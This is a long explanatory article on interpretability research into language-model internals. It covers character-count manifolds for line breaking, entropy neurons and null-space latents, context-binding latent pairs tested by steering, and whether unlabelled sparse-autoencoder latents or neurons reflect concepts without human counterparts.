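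It is less clear how arbitrary the divisions are. Bhalla and colleagues argue that several tilings can describe one curve equally well, which could explain why some latents don't reappear when training uses a new seed. In Haiku, though, dictionaries of different sizes divided the line in similar ways. Gurnee and colleagues suspect that the start of the line anchors the divisions. They did find some splitting, such as three latents that all covered about 20 to 45 characters. One fired at all line widths, another mainly in wide text, and the third mainly near the end of a line.

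### The same count in open models

Haiku's weights are not public, so other researchers looked for the curve in open models. In *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, Sinii and Balagansky (2026) wrapped 1,000 web documents to 150 characters per line and measured how many of the newlines each model predicted correctly. The GPT-2 models predicted between 12 and 20 per cent, while Pythia-410M, which is much smaller than the largest GPT-2, predicted 64 per cent. Gemma 2 models predicted 71 to 78 per cent. Sinii and Balagansky think the training data matters more than scale.

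They then trained linear probes to predict the character count at each layer, and measured how much of the variation in the average activations fitted into three dimensions:

| Model | Best layer | Probe $R^2$ | Variance in three dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 11 | 0.87 | 93.9% |
| Qwen3 8B | 5 | 0.85 | 95.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5 | 0.79 | 97.1% |
| Pythia-160M | 3 | 0.74 | 95.4% |
| Pythia-410M | 6 | 0.72 | 97.4% |
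| Gemma 3 4B | 18 | 0.49 | 98.2% |
| GPT-2 | 6 | 0.36 | 78.8% |

The models that break lines well generally have a smooth curve, while GPT-2's is much less coherent. But a model needs more than a readable character count to break lines well. The probe read the count slightly better from Pythia-160M than from Pythia-410M, although Pythia-160M predicted only 36 per cent of newlines.

Unlike in Haiku, the count is clearest in later layers, never in the first two, and three dimensions usually hold almost all of the variation. These differences may come partly from the experiment, in which every line has the same width. The number of characters remaining is then roughly 150 minus the count, so a probe for the count can also use the number remaining, which a model computes later. The Anthropic team used many widths, which separates the two quantities.

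Gemma 3 4B differs most. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) finds a smooth spiral in this model only at about layers 18 to 22. In early layers, the averages look more like a line compressed at one end. But intervening on the count subspace has a stronger effect in layers 0 to 5, so the model may not rely on the count most in the layer where the shape is clearest.

Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) provide causal evidence from Llama 3.1 8B in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*. Removing three dimensions at layer 5 sharply increased line-breaking errors at every width tested, while removing three random dimensions had almost no effect. They also trained a small add-on to the model's weights to make the count follow an ideal helix, the shape of a coiled spring, without training it on the correct line breaks. The average error fell from 13.5 characters to 7.3, compared with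 4.6 after ordinary training on the task.

However, when they copied only the improved helix back into the original model, the error barely changed, falling to 12.9. Training towards the helix must have changed something else that later layers use. The three-dimensional shape matters for line breaking, but it doesn't fully describe how this model does it.

Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026), in *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, describe a related mechanism for other lengths. They asked Llama 3.1 70B to write sentences with a given number of words and found three attention heads in one layer that respond more strongly as the sentence nears its end. As in Haiku, target lengths and current positions lie on matching curves, and their comparison shows ringing. The heads are also active near the ends of tweets, DNA sequences and cells in text tables. When the model reads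 several strings of equal length, it stores that length at each closing delimiter. Replacing the activations there with ones from shorter strings made the model predict that the next string would end early.

### Descriptions that miss the count

Sinii and Balagansky also searched public SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and GPT-2. They ranked latents by how much their average activity varied with the character count. Many of the top latents have hill-shaped profiles, like those in Haiku. One in Llama peaks at about 62 characters and one in Gemma at about 69. The peaks of the top 20 in each model are spread across nearly the whole line. In Llama and Gemma, the subspace spanned by the selected latents contains almost all of the curve.

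The automated descriptions of these latents often sounded plausible but missed their role in counting. Sinii and Balagansky don't report how often this happened. The counting role is easy to miss because the passages that activate the Llama latent most strongly needn't share a topic, word or grammatical form. They share a newline about 62 characters earlier, which is about 15 tokens back at four characters per token. A short excerpt might not include the newline, and even if it did, the describing model would still have to count the characters.

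Rank correlation could miss these hill-shaped latents too. A plot of average activity against the known count shows them immediately, but researchers would only think to make that plot if they already suspected that the count matters.

### When the curve forms during training

A transformer with random weights can contain a signal for position, so it matters whether the counting curve is learned. *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers* (Chaudhari, 2026) followed a small transformer as it learned to predict line breaks in synthetic text. The curve emerged fairly abruptly, at the same time as the model began to predict line breaks accurately.

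Chaudhari also removed the count subspace at different stages of training. Early on, this had no effect. As the curve approached its final shape, removing the subspace increasingly harmed the model's predictions and made it less likely to produce a newline. This links the curve to a learned ability, at least in a small model trained at one line width.

### A familiar variable in an unexpected form

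The Anthropic team failed to find the mechanism when they first tried probes and interventions without a dictionary, even though the number of characters in a line is an ordinary idea that anyone can check. They had not thought to separate the current count from the line width, did not expect the width to appear only on newline tokens, and began by looking for a single direction. Some of their early probes targeted a mixture of quantities that the model doesn't represent cleanly.

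The latents were hard to label, but they showed the team which separate quantities to measure and where to look. The team could then calculate the true count for every token and plot the curve. The latents turned out to be pieces of a variable that people already had a name for, though the model stored it in an unfamiliar way.

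## Interventions in the running model: output uncertainty and context-dependent latents

The Anthropic team that studied line breaks in Claude 3.5 Haiku knew the true character count for every token, so they could compare each intervention with the number they were trying to change. Most unexplained dense latents have no such known number, but researchers can still alter a latent's direction while the model runs and observe how the output changes. Sun and colleagues did this in Gemma 2 2B for two kinds of dense latent that are hard to interpret from lists of example tokens. One kind, in the last layer, seems to affect how certain the model is about the next token. The other, in the middle layers, seems to affect which of a text's subjects the model writes about next.

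### What an intervention adds to a correlation

A latent whose activity rises with the model's uncertainty might help set that uncertainty, or something else, such as a rare word, might cause both. Removing only the latent's direction from the activation helps to separate these cases, because the output changes only if later computation depends on that direction.

Correlations can also miss latents that matter. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) compares a score based on activations with the effects of removing latents. In 213 of the 548 cases where removal had a non-negligible effect, the latent never fired on the prompt's final token, the only token the score used.

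*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) shows that interventions can also mislead when they copy part of an activation from one prompt to another. Suppose an activation has two coordinates. The first is 1 for one kind of prompt and −1 for another, but later layers ignore it. The second controls the output but is 0 on every prompt. Replacing the component of $(1, 0)$ along the diagonal $(1, 1)$ with that of $(-1, 0)$ gives $(0, -1)$. This changes the output, so the diagonal looks like a variable the model uses, even though the output doesn't depend on the kind of prompt without the intervention. Dense latents may be especially prone to this problem because their directions may not align with the model's own variables.

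### Directions that hardly affect the next token

After the last layer, a language model normalises the residual stream vector and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. This gives every token a score, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. A singular value decomposition of the unembedding matrix finds perpendicular directions in the residual stream and ranks them by how much a step along each one changes the logits. In GPT-2 small, the weakest dozen or so of the 768 singular directions have almost no effect on the logits. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) calls the space they span an effective null space.

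Sun and colleagues measured how much of each latent's encoder direction lies in the ten weakest directions of Gemma 2 2B. In the layer 25 dictionary, the share is below 0.2 for 99.6 per cent of the 16,384 latents. Three quarters of the remaining 60 or so are dense, and these make up 40 per cent of the layer's dense latents. The tokens they promote are mostly ones the model barely learned in training.

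A random direction in a 2,304-dimensional space has about 0.07 of its length in any given ten dimensions, so the cut-off of 0.2 is roughly three times the chance level. This is still lenient, because a latent that just reaches the cut-off has 96 per cent of its squared length outside the null space.

### How a null-space direction can change uncertainty

Output entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens:

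$$H = -\sum_v p_v \log p_v$$

where $p_v$ is the probability of token $v$. It is zero when one token has all the probability and highest when every token is equally likely.

A direction that barely affects the logits directly can still change the entropy through the final normalisation. Gemma uses RMSNorm, which divides the vector by its length, up to a constant factor. Lengthening the vector along a null-space direction therefore shrinks its other components, including those that determine the logits.

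Suppose the part that determines the logits has length 3 and the null-space part, at right angles to it, has length 4. The whole vector has length 5. Suppose also that only two tokens are possible and that the gap between their logits is three times the normalised length of the first part:

| | Null-space part present | Removed | Removed, divisor frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divisor | 5 | 3 | 5 |
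| Gap between logits | 1.8 | 3.0 | 1.8 |
| Probability of the likelier token | 86% | 95% | 86% |
| Entropy (nats) | 0.41 | 0.19 | 0.41 |

The more likely token stays the same, but the model is more confident without the null-space part. Freezing the divisor at its original value removes this effect, so researchers can freeze the divisor to check whether a direction works through normalisation.

### Removing latent 14325

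Sun and colleagues ran this check on the latents with more than 0.3 of their encoder direction in the null space, taking one from each antipodal pair. For each latent, they fixed the residual stream's component along the decoder direction at the value given by the SAE's decoder bias, then measured the change in entropy on 10,000 tokens of web text. They used 50 randomly chosen latents as controls.

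Some null-space latents changed the entropy far more than the controls did, and latent 14325 had by far the largest effect. Removing its direction made the model more confident, but the change was much smaller with the RMSNorm divisor frozen. The combined activity of latent 14325 and its opposite, 13748, correlates strongly with output entropy.

The random controls are weak because most of them are sparse latents, as in the team's retraining experiment. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter control in a different experiment, with random latents that fire about as often and as strongly as the ones being tested. A similar control here would show whether latent 14325 is unusual even among dense latents or only compared with latents in general.

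The drop in entropy could also have a more mechanical explanation. Removing any large null-space component shortens the vector and raises confidence, even if that component is the same on every token. The size of this effect depends on the decoder bias. The intervention mainly removes variation between tokens if the bias is close to the direction's usual value, but also changes the vector's average length if the bias is far from it. A constant component could not correlate with entropy, so the observed correlation counts against a purely mechanical explanation.

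### Entropy neurons

Researchers had already found this mechanism without SAEs. Gurnee and colleagues studied GPT-2 neurons that recur across seeds and described last-layer neurons that have large output weights but hardly affect the logits. They named these entropy neurons. Training penalises large weights, so these neurons probably do something useful.

Stolfo and colleagues found that entropy neurons write almost entirely into the null space. They set each neuron to its average value and measured the change in the model's loss, both with the normalisation divisor free to change and with it frozen. In GPT-2 small, freezing the divisor made no significant difference for 100 random neurons, but it substantially reduced the effect for six entropy neurons, in some cases to a small fraction. Because this test keeps each neuron's average contribution, a constant addition to the vector's length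 can't explain the result.

Normalisation accounts for about 80 per cent of the neurons' effect in GPT-2, Llama 2 7B and Phi-2, but about 40 per cent in Pythia and the first-generation Gemma 2B. Freezing the divisor reduced latent 14325's effect in Gemma 2 2B without eliminating it, which is unsurprising given these figures.

In another test, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, replaced the normalisation layers of GPT-2 models with fixed linear functions and fine-tuned the models to work without them. In GPT-2 Medium, setting any of the three strongest entropy neurons to its average then had no effect on the loss. Ordinary fine-tuning also weakened these neurons, but their effect disappeared only in the model without normalisation. The model without normalisation was overconfident, with an average output entropy of 2.53 compared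 with 2.86 in the original.

The neurons' behaviour on text suggests why example tokens explain so little. One strong entropy neuron in GPT-2 small slightly increases the loss when the model is right, but prevents very large losses when the model is confidently wrong. In one passage, the model wrongly gave "otherapy" a high probability after "Mes", and the neuron fired on "Mes" and reduced the loss. The neuron also responds to repetition. Stolfo and colleagues gave the model 100 tokens twice in a row and, during the second copy, capped the neuron at its average from the first. The entropy fell by up to 70 per cent. The neuron's activity depends on induction heads, which are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current text and copy what came next. Almost any word can be part of a repeated passage, so the words on which the neuron fires need not have anything in common.

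In *INTRYGUE*, Kuleshova, Volodichev and colleagues (2026) found the same connection when models answer questions from a supplied document. Disabling the induction heads reduced the activity of entropy neurons. Disabling the entropy neurons lowered the entropy, while disabling random neurons had almost no effect.

"Uncertainty" may still be an incomplete label. Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025), in *Context Copying Modulation*, gave models false statements to see whether they would repeat them. One prompt stated that Kentucky's official language is Japanese and then asked for the language again. The small model Phi-1.5 normally answered "English", but without its entropy neurons it answered "Japanese". Such switches are rare:

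| Phi-1.5's original answer | Switched to the false statement without entropy neurons | Without random neurons |
|---|---|---|
| What it had learned in training | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| Neither that nor the false statement | 2.5% | 0.3% |

Multiplying all logits by the same positive number cannot change which is highest, so rescaling alone doesn't explain these switches. The neurons probably also make small direct changes to the logits.

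Entropy neurons do not fully explain a model's confidence. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) finds largely the same entropy neurons in base models and their post-trained versions, even though the two differ in confidence.

### Null-space latents that leave entropy alone

Sun and colleagues found that removing some of the null-space latents had a negligible effect on entropy. They suggest that these latents may instead carry a signal related to attention sinks, which are tokens that attention heads attend to when no other token is relevant. *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks* (2024) links this signal to the same weak directions of the unembedding matrix.

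If this is correct, the latents represent a variable that the model no longer uses. No attention follows layer 25, so removing an attention signal there could affect the output only through the logits or the normalisation. The same direction might matter a great deal in an earlier layer, so a small effect at one layer is poor evidence that a latent is an artifact.

### Latents that follow different subjects in different texts

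Several dense latents in the middle layers stay active over whole phrases and passages, and position in the text doesn't explain the pattern. If a latent with a density of 30 per cent fired independently on each token, its runs of activity would average only $1/(1 - 0.3) \approx 1.4$ tokens. Within an antipodal pair, the active latent often changes when the text moves to another subject.

The subjects differ from text to text:

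| Layer and pair | Text | First latent | Second latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 12: 7541, 2009 | A | Facts about a casino | The search for a buyer |
| | B | Healthcare | A press conference |
| Layer 13: 15275, 11449 | C | Children's mental health | A podcast |
| | D | Promotions at a restaurant chain | Financial measures |

Automated descriptions vary in the same way. When five examples of latent 7541 came from a single text, the describing model produced specific descriptions, such as a particular series of books or the band Greta Van Fleet. When the examples came from different texts, its descriptions were vague, such as "Lists or enumerations of related items or concepts".

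Sun and colleagues call these context-binding latents. They suggest that each pair's line acts as a register, a storage place whose content depends on the text. One side of the line might stand for the casino in one article and for healthcare in another.

### The steering test

To find out whether these lines affect what the model writes, the team pushed the activations towards each side in turn:

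1. They gave Gemma 2 2B a text of at least 400 tokens and collected the phrases of five or more tokens on which each latent had fired.
2. The model continued the text without any intervention. Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, judged whether the continuation was more like the first latent's phrases, more like the second's, or unclear.
3. The model then continued the text again while the team steered it towards the first latent, and once more while they steered it towards the second. The judge assessed both continuations in the same way.

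Steering changed the activation $x$ of the last token at each step of the continuation to

$$x' = x - Px + 2a\,d$$

where $Px$ is the part of $x$ in the subspace spanned by the pair, $d$ is the direction of the chosen latent and $a$ is the strength at which it had fired earlier in the text.

In text A, steering towards latent 7541 produced a continuation about the casino, and steering towards latent 2009 produced one about the search for a buyer. In text B, steering towards the same two latents produced continuations about healthcare and the press conference, respectively.

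An unsteered continuation may already favour one subject, so the team counted flips, cases where steering changed the judge's answer. For example, if the model would have written about the casino and steering towards latent 2009 makes it write about the buyer, the flip is correct. A pair's score is the share of its flips that are correct. The team classified pairs above 75 per cent as context-binding, and the layer 13 pair in the table scored 81.5 per cent.

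If flips went either way at random, a pair with 40 flips would reach 75 per cent only about once in 900 attempts, so the scores are probably not due to chance. But they leave out the continuations that steering did not change, so a pair with little influence on the text could still score well.

The test's main strength is that it compares opposite directions. Steering can damage a model's writing, but general damage would not explain why opposite pushes lead to the expected subjects. Steering along a random line would still be a useful additional control. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen, 2026) found that strong pushes in random directions reduced the variety of a model's vocabulary by a third.

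They also show that steering strength can change the kind of effect a direction has. In the small chat model Qwen3-1.7B, they steered with a latent labelled as the model's disclaimer about being an AI. At baseline, 87.5 per cent of answers to questions about the model's identity included this disclaimer. Under moderate steering, the model instead answered in the voice of a contemplative philosopher, though only a minority of those answers were fully coherent. Sun and colleagues' main test used a single multiple of each latent's earlier activity, so the pairs might behave differently under weaker or stronger steering.

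### A register or a fixed but abstract property

The effect depends heavily on the text. For the 11 best-scoring pairs, in layers 12 to 17, the judge's answer was "unclear" only 2.4 to 5.1 per cent of the time when the example phrases came from the same text, but 53 to 80 per cent of the time when they came from other texts. For the casino pair, the rate rose from 4.3 to 71.1 per cent.

This is strong evidence against a fixed topic. If latent 7541 always represented casinos, examples from other texts would work nearly as well. But the latent could still have a fixed meaning more abstract than a topic. Casino facts and healthcare could both be background information, while the search for a buyer and a press conference are both events. A latent for background information would fit both texts. Steering towards it in an article about a casino would produce more casino facts, because the article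 supplies the topic. A judge with examples from unrelated articles might not notice the shared property and would answer "unclear". Two texts are far too few to establish this property, since many others would fit them equally well.

Sun and colleagues regard the specific continuations as support for the register, but acknowledge that it is difficult to rule out a general property that is hard to interpret. The register also requires another mechanism, because a position on one line can indicate which of two subjects is active and how strongly, but can't by itself specify "casino". Later layers would have to find the subject elsewhere, perhaps by attending to earlier tokens on the same side of the line. Earlier research has found that language models track which entities and attributes belong together in a text, but the steering test does not show that these pairs are involved in this tracking.

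Context-dependent effects are also common among other latents. Hoang and colleagues studied three SAEs for layer 12 of the same model, the layer of the casino pair. They removed one latent at a time in different prompts and compared the changes in the logits. Only 25 of the 10,632 latents associated with facts about cities changed the logits in one consistent direction, as did only 3 of the 239 latents associated with tasks such as copying or translating a word from earlier in the prompt.

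Removing nine of the copying latents together reduced accuracy on a word-labelling task from 100 to 18 per cent, while removing similarly active latents reduced it only to 94 per cent. A copying latent promotes "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another while performing the same function. The context-binding pairs could likewise have one fixed function and still produce a different subject in every text.

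Moving a passage into a different article could help distinguish the two readings. If latent 7541 represents a fixed property of the casino facts, it should usually fire on them wherever they appear in the same role. If it is a register instead, the two latents could swap subjects, for example when the article begins with the search for a buyer and introduces the casino later.

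## What would show that an unlabelled latent is a concept without a human counterpart

Sun and colleagues explained less than half of the dense latents they studied in Gemma 2 2B. Some of the rest could be concepts that the language model has and people lack, but Sun and colleagues suggest two more ordinary possibilities. Some may be noisy sums of rare variables, and others may lie in the right subspace but along the wrong axes.

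Both kinds would be hard to describe even if every underlying variable had an ordinary name. Suppose a latent fires whenever any of 20 independent variables is present, and each is present on 1 per cent of tokens. A perfect description of one variable would cover only about 5.5 per cent of the latent's activations. Similarly, if a direction mixes ten independent, equally strong variables in equal parts, its value has a correlation of only 0.32 with each of them.

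The explained share is also rough, because it depends on the cutoffs for each class and on one choice of dictionary size and sparsity per layer. Assigning a latent to a class doesn't always explain it. "Null-space latent", for example, describes where a direction lies, and removing some of these latents hardly affects the model's entropy. The null-space and alphabet classes cover up to 60 per cent of the dense latents in the last layer, so most of the unexplained ones are probably in earlier layers.

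### From a missing label to a missing concept

To get from a missing label to a concept that people lack, an argument has to establish four things:

1. No tested description predicts when the latent fires.
2. No other description in human terms would do better.
3. The latent is the right unit to describe.
4. The language model uses it as a concept.

Failed descriptions are poor evidence that no description exists, because the tools that write them can miss what a neuron or latent does. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that promotes the word "John" when the prompt concerns either John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, or the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description based on when the neuron fires doesn't mention John. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, 2026) describes a neuron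 for the Titanic that seemed to have unrelated functions. It was often detecting that the word "boat" came next, which the labelling tool missed because it used only earlier text.

In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Cammarata now estimates that about 90 per cent of neuron poles (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) in Qwen3-32B have one main function. The models and thresholds differ, so better tools explain only part of the change. Still, anyone who had treated the unlabelled neurons of 2023 as concepts without a human counterpart would probably have been wrong about most of them.

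A single latent can also be the wrong unit to interpret. The latents that divided a line of text into ranges looked vague individually, but together they represented a character count. In the casino pair, each article has an obvious subject, but the subject changes between articles, so a search for one theme across them fails.

Other latents have a function that people can state but wouldn't call a concept. For example, the latent that makes Gemma less certain by lengthening its residual stream vector fires on text with no clear theme, but one sentence is enough to describe what it does.

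Finally, a latent could fit no description because it is noise. Showing that it is a concept without a human counterpart therefore requires evidence that it carries useful information, and the best example of how to collect such evidence comes from chess.

### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

AlphaZero is a DeepMind system that learned chess by playing against itself, without human games. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues searched AlphaZero's activations for concepts that people didn't already have. They define a concept as a unit of knowledge and test for one by checking whether another player can learn it and use it to solve new problems.

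They began with the lines of play that AlphaZero considers before choosing a move. If $z_t^+$ is the activation at step $t$ of the line it prefers and $z_t^-$ the activation at the same step of a worse line, they looked for the vector $v$ that solves

$$\min \lVert v\rVert_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v\cdot z_t^+ \ge v\cdot z_t^- \ \text{ for all } t$$

The method finds a sparse direction along which the preferred line always scores at least as high as the alternative. For plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece, it reverses the inequality.

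Fewer than 2 per cent of the candidate vectors passed the next two filters. The first tested whether a weaker, earlier version of AlphaZero could learn the concept from example positions and then choose the final version's moves in new ones. As a control, the researchers trained the weaker version on random positions from AlphaZero's games, which helped much less. This filter removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates. The second kept a vector only if directions from AlphaZero's games reconstructed it better than directions from human games, which removed 27.1 per cent of the remainder.

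Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn the surviving concepts. Each first solved puzzles illustrating three or four concepts, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and finally solved new puzzles for the same concepts. The researchers never named or described the concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
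|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

The combined score rose from 25 to 47 per cent. Scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, but their counts imply a standard error of at least 0.32 if each concept is one observation. The gain would then have a p-value of about 0.02 at best, which is weaker evidence than the published error suggests.

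The grandmaster study also had no control group like the one for the weaker version of AlphaZero. Seeing a series of strange but strong moves may simply have prompted the grandmasters to look for strange moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this, but think that players this strong already search for non-obvious ideas. A second group that studied solutions for unrelated concepts would have shown whether this was the case.

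One of the concepts shows what a learnable idea without a name might look like. In one puzzle, AlphaZero moves a bishop to provoke a small pawn weakness, which makes a queen sacrifice work several moves later. In another, it prepares to push a pawn away from its own king. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of the four puzzles before studying it and two of four afterwards. The researchers describe the concept as using tactical weaknesses for long-term aims, but warn that this description may not capture it fully. Chess players already knew the elements, but their combination surprised the grandmaster.

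The concept vectors also need to affect play. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the work, tested this with human-labelled strategic themes. Pushing AlphaZero's activations towards a theme's vector helped it solve more puzzles on that theme, especially when the vector had identified the theme well in unseen positions. This supports the method, although the test did not include the new concepts.

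An ordinary unlabelled latent starts as a much weaker candidate for such a concept than the chess vectors did. The chess vectors came from a search for reasons to prefer one plan over another, but nearly all of them still failed the filters. A dictionary includes a latent because it helps to reconstruct activations, whether or not it helps with any task.

### Coining words for a model's concepts

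The grandmasters learned from examples because no words existed for what they were learning. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) start from the premise that people and machines have different concepts, and argue that researchers should coin terms for the differences.

Their method adds a new word to a model's vocabulary and trains only the vector for that word, using examples of preferred responses. Users can then put the word in ordinary prompts. Of the three words they tried, one controls the length of a response, another produces more varied responses, and the third stands for the model's own idea of a good response. The third word's effect on the output gives some evidence of what that idea is.

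The first two words teach human concepts to the model. Only the third teaches a model's concept to humans, which is the relevant direction here, and even it starts from the human word "good". A harder test would start from an unlabelled latent, train a word that activates it, and check whether people who see the word in use can predict its effect in new prompts.

Hewitt and colleagues also consider the objection that existing language is sufficient because a long enough description could express any concept. They accept that this may be possible, but reply that long descriptions are unwieldy. Without the word "house", for example, people would struggle to talk about houseboats and courthouses. On this view, having a human counterpart is a matter of degree. A latent that takes a page to describe has a counterpart in principle, but it is hard to use.

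They add that successful words are neither too specific nor too general. Being too general may be a particular problem for dense latents. Learning that a latent with a density of 0.1 per cent is active provides about 10 bits of information, compared with only 1.7 bits for a latent with a density of 30 per cent. Few words apply to a third of all text, and those that do, such as "thing", convey little by themselves.

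### Four criteria and one unexplained pair

Ronge and colleagues adopt a definition under which part of a network represents a human concept if it activates when the input contains instances of the concept, and if manipulating it changes the concept's role in the model's predictions. The first condition can't be tested for a concept that nobody has yet, because nobody can pick out its instances. Four other criteria can replace it. The latent should recur across seeds, affect the output in a specific way, still appear under another decomposition, and activate in a pattern that people can learn to predict.

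Sun and colleagues could not readily interpret the antipodal pair of latents along the first principal component of Gemma 2 2B's activations, so the pair is a good case for these tests.

| Criterion | What would count | Evidence for the pair |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrence | The same latents return under new seeds | They return at different sparsities and dictionary sizes, but nobody has reported a test with new seeds |
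| Causal effect | Changing the value has a specific, predictable effect | No published test isolates the pair |
| Another decomposition | A method with different assumptions finds the same direction | Principal component analysis finds it, but also favours high variance |
| Learnability | People predict the latents on new text | No published test |

The pair will probably pass the recurrence test, but that would be weak evidence. The first principal component depends only on the activations, and even random data has one. Because it is the direction with the most variance, training strongly pushes every SAE to reconstruct it.

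The agreement between the two decompositions is weak for the same reason. It is also incomplete, because a latent with a cosine similarity of 0.75 has 44 per cent of its squared length outside the component. A better comparison would use a transcoder, which has to predict what the model computes next. Deng and colleagues' linear channel absorbs the leading components, so the pair might disappear from a dictionary with such a channel even though the direction remained in the activations.

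Removing the 24 leading components from layer 12 nearly tripled the model's cross-entropy, but this doesn't show what the first component does. It would be more informative to swap its values between tokens, as Mannes and colleagues did with position latents in vision models, and to predict beforehand which outputs would change.

A few unusually long token vectors could also explain the pair. In GPT-2 small, the first token's vector is more than ten times as long as the others. In a context of 64 tokens, it would account for at least 61 per cent of the total squared length, enough to determine the first component almost alone. If a few tokens in Gemma have similarly long vectors, the pair may track those tokens at its extremes and mostly noise elsewhere. Researchers could check this by leaving out the longest vectors and recalculating the component.

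The learning test would be cheap to run. People would see a marked token in a passage, guess which latent of the pair was active and then be told the answer. After some practice, they would guess on 100 new passages without feedback. Someone guessing at random would have about a 3 per cent chance of getting 60 or more right. The passages should come in sets that have the same marked word in a similar position, so that people can't succeed by learning a familiar property that happens to correlate with which latent is active. A control group should train on a random direction with similar variance.

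If people succeeded and could state the rule, the pair would have a human counterpart that researchers had overlooked. If they succeeded but couldn't state the rule, they would be in much the same position as the grandmasters. Strictly speaking, people would then have acquired the concept, giving it a human counterpart, so success could show at most that it lacked one before.

If people failed, the result would be harder to interpret, because they would also fail on a noisy sum. A second network could help, as the weaker version of AlphaZero did. But it would have to get better at some task, not just learn to predict the latent, since a network could probably learn to predict a random network's latents too.

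For now, the pair is a stable direction in the activations, and there is no good evidence that it is a concept of any kind.

### Do models and people arrive at the same concepts?

Researchers disagree about whether to expect cases like this. Ronge and colleagues mention the natural abstraction hypothesis, which is that language models and other cognitive systems converge on concepts similar to human ones. If this is right, most unlabelled latents should turn out to be familiar ideas, mixtures of them or noise. Ronge and colleagues also cite the opposite view, that there is no principled reason for SAE features to be interpretable by humans, and that features may become less interpretable as models grow.

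Chess provides some of the best evidence that neural networks converge on human concepts. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) reports that probes could recover many human chess concepts from AlphaZero's activations, although its training included no human games and did not reward human-like play. Language models are trained on text that people wrote, so they should be even more likely to converge on human concepts.

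Hewitt and colleagues expect the gap to widen again. They argue that machines became easier to understand while catching up with people, but that a superhuman system by definition does things people don't yet know how to do. They also note that changing a single meaningless word in a prompt can drastically alter a model's response, which no human concept seems to explain.

AlphaZero supports part of each view, because it learned many of the concepts that people use and some that world champions had missed. Schut and colleagues tried to measure the difference by passing 17,184 positions from human games and the same number from AlphaZero's games through the network. In one late layer, the human positions spanned 7,857 independent directions and AlphaZero's spanned 8,269, about 5 per cent more. The number of directions is only a rough proxy for the number of concepts, but it suggests that the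 extra concepts are few compared with the shared ones.

Unlabelled latents are only weak evidence against convergence, because bad tools, mixed variables and noise all produce them too. SAEs also find latents with good labels in random networks, so finding a good label does little to support convergence. Even a labelled latent may represent a concept without an exact human counterpart. Hewitt and colleagues discuss a "sentiment neuron" that OpenAI found in 2017 and suggest giving its concept a new name, as a reminder that it probably differs from human ideas of sentiment in systematic ways.

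### If neurons are the better unit

Some researchers think that SAE latents are the wrong place to look for concepts. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as SAEs. Cammarata goes further and argues that researchers misread the original evidence for superposition. In this account, neurons usually come to detect things related to what they already detected. For example, one that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself". Cammarata reports that 90 per cent of poles have one main job, about 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained, but cautions that these figures come from preliminary audits and depend on what counts as one job.

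Two more detailed studies followed in November 2026. Shone and Dunlap found that neurons add two unrelated concepts to the output at once in about 1 per cent of sampled cases or fewer. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested descriptions of neurons in the model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. A judging model that read a description could tell passages on which the neuron fired from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. Its token-by-token simulations recovered 73 per cent of the recoverable damage from removing the neuron.

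In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) selected neurons with a Claude agent or a simple similarity search. Steering models with these neurons worked about as well as trained methods, but the neurons usually detected harmful text less well than trained classifiers.

If these results hold generally, an unlabelled latent is more likely to be an awkward combination of readable neurons than a concept without a human counterpart. The inference is weaker for dense latents. Tigges and colleagues find that descriptions are most precise when a neuron fires strongly, and that neurons exert most of their influence in the top and bottom 3 per cent of their activations, but dense latents are active far more often than that.

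Sparsity also varies between models. Tigges and colleagues could remove the weakest 92.2 per cent of neuron activations in the selected parts of one model while raising its loss by only 2.9 per cent. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) allowed the same rise in loss in 23 open models and found that the Gemma 3 models had to keep between 21.5 and 37.9 per cent of their neurons on each token. The average neuron in the Gemma 3 models was therefore needed on more than a fifth of tokens, which would make it dense by the standard Sun and colleagues apply to latents. Switching from latents to neurons doesn't get rid of dense units, at least in those models.

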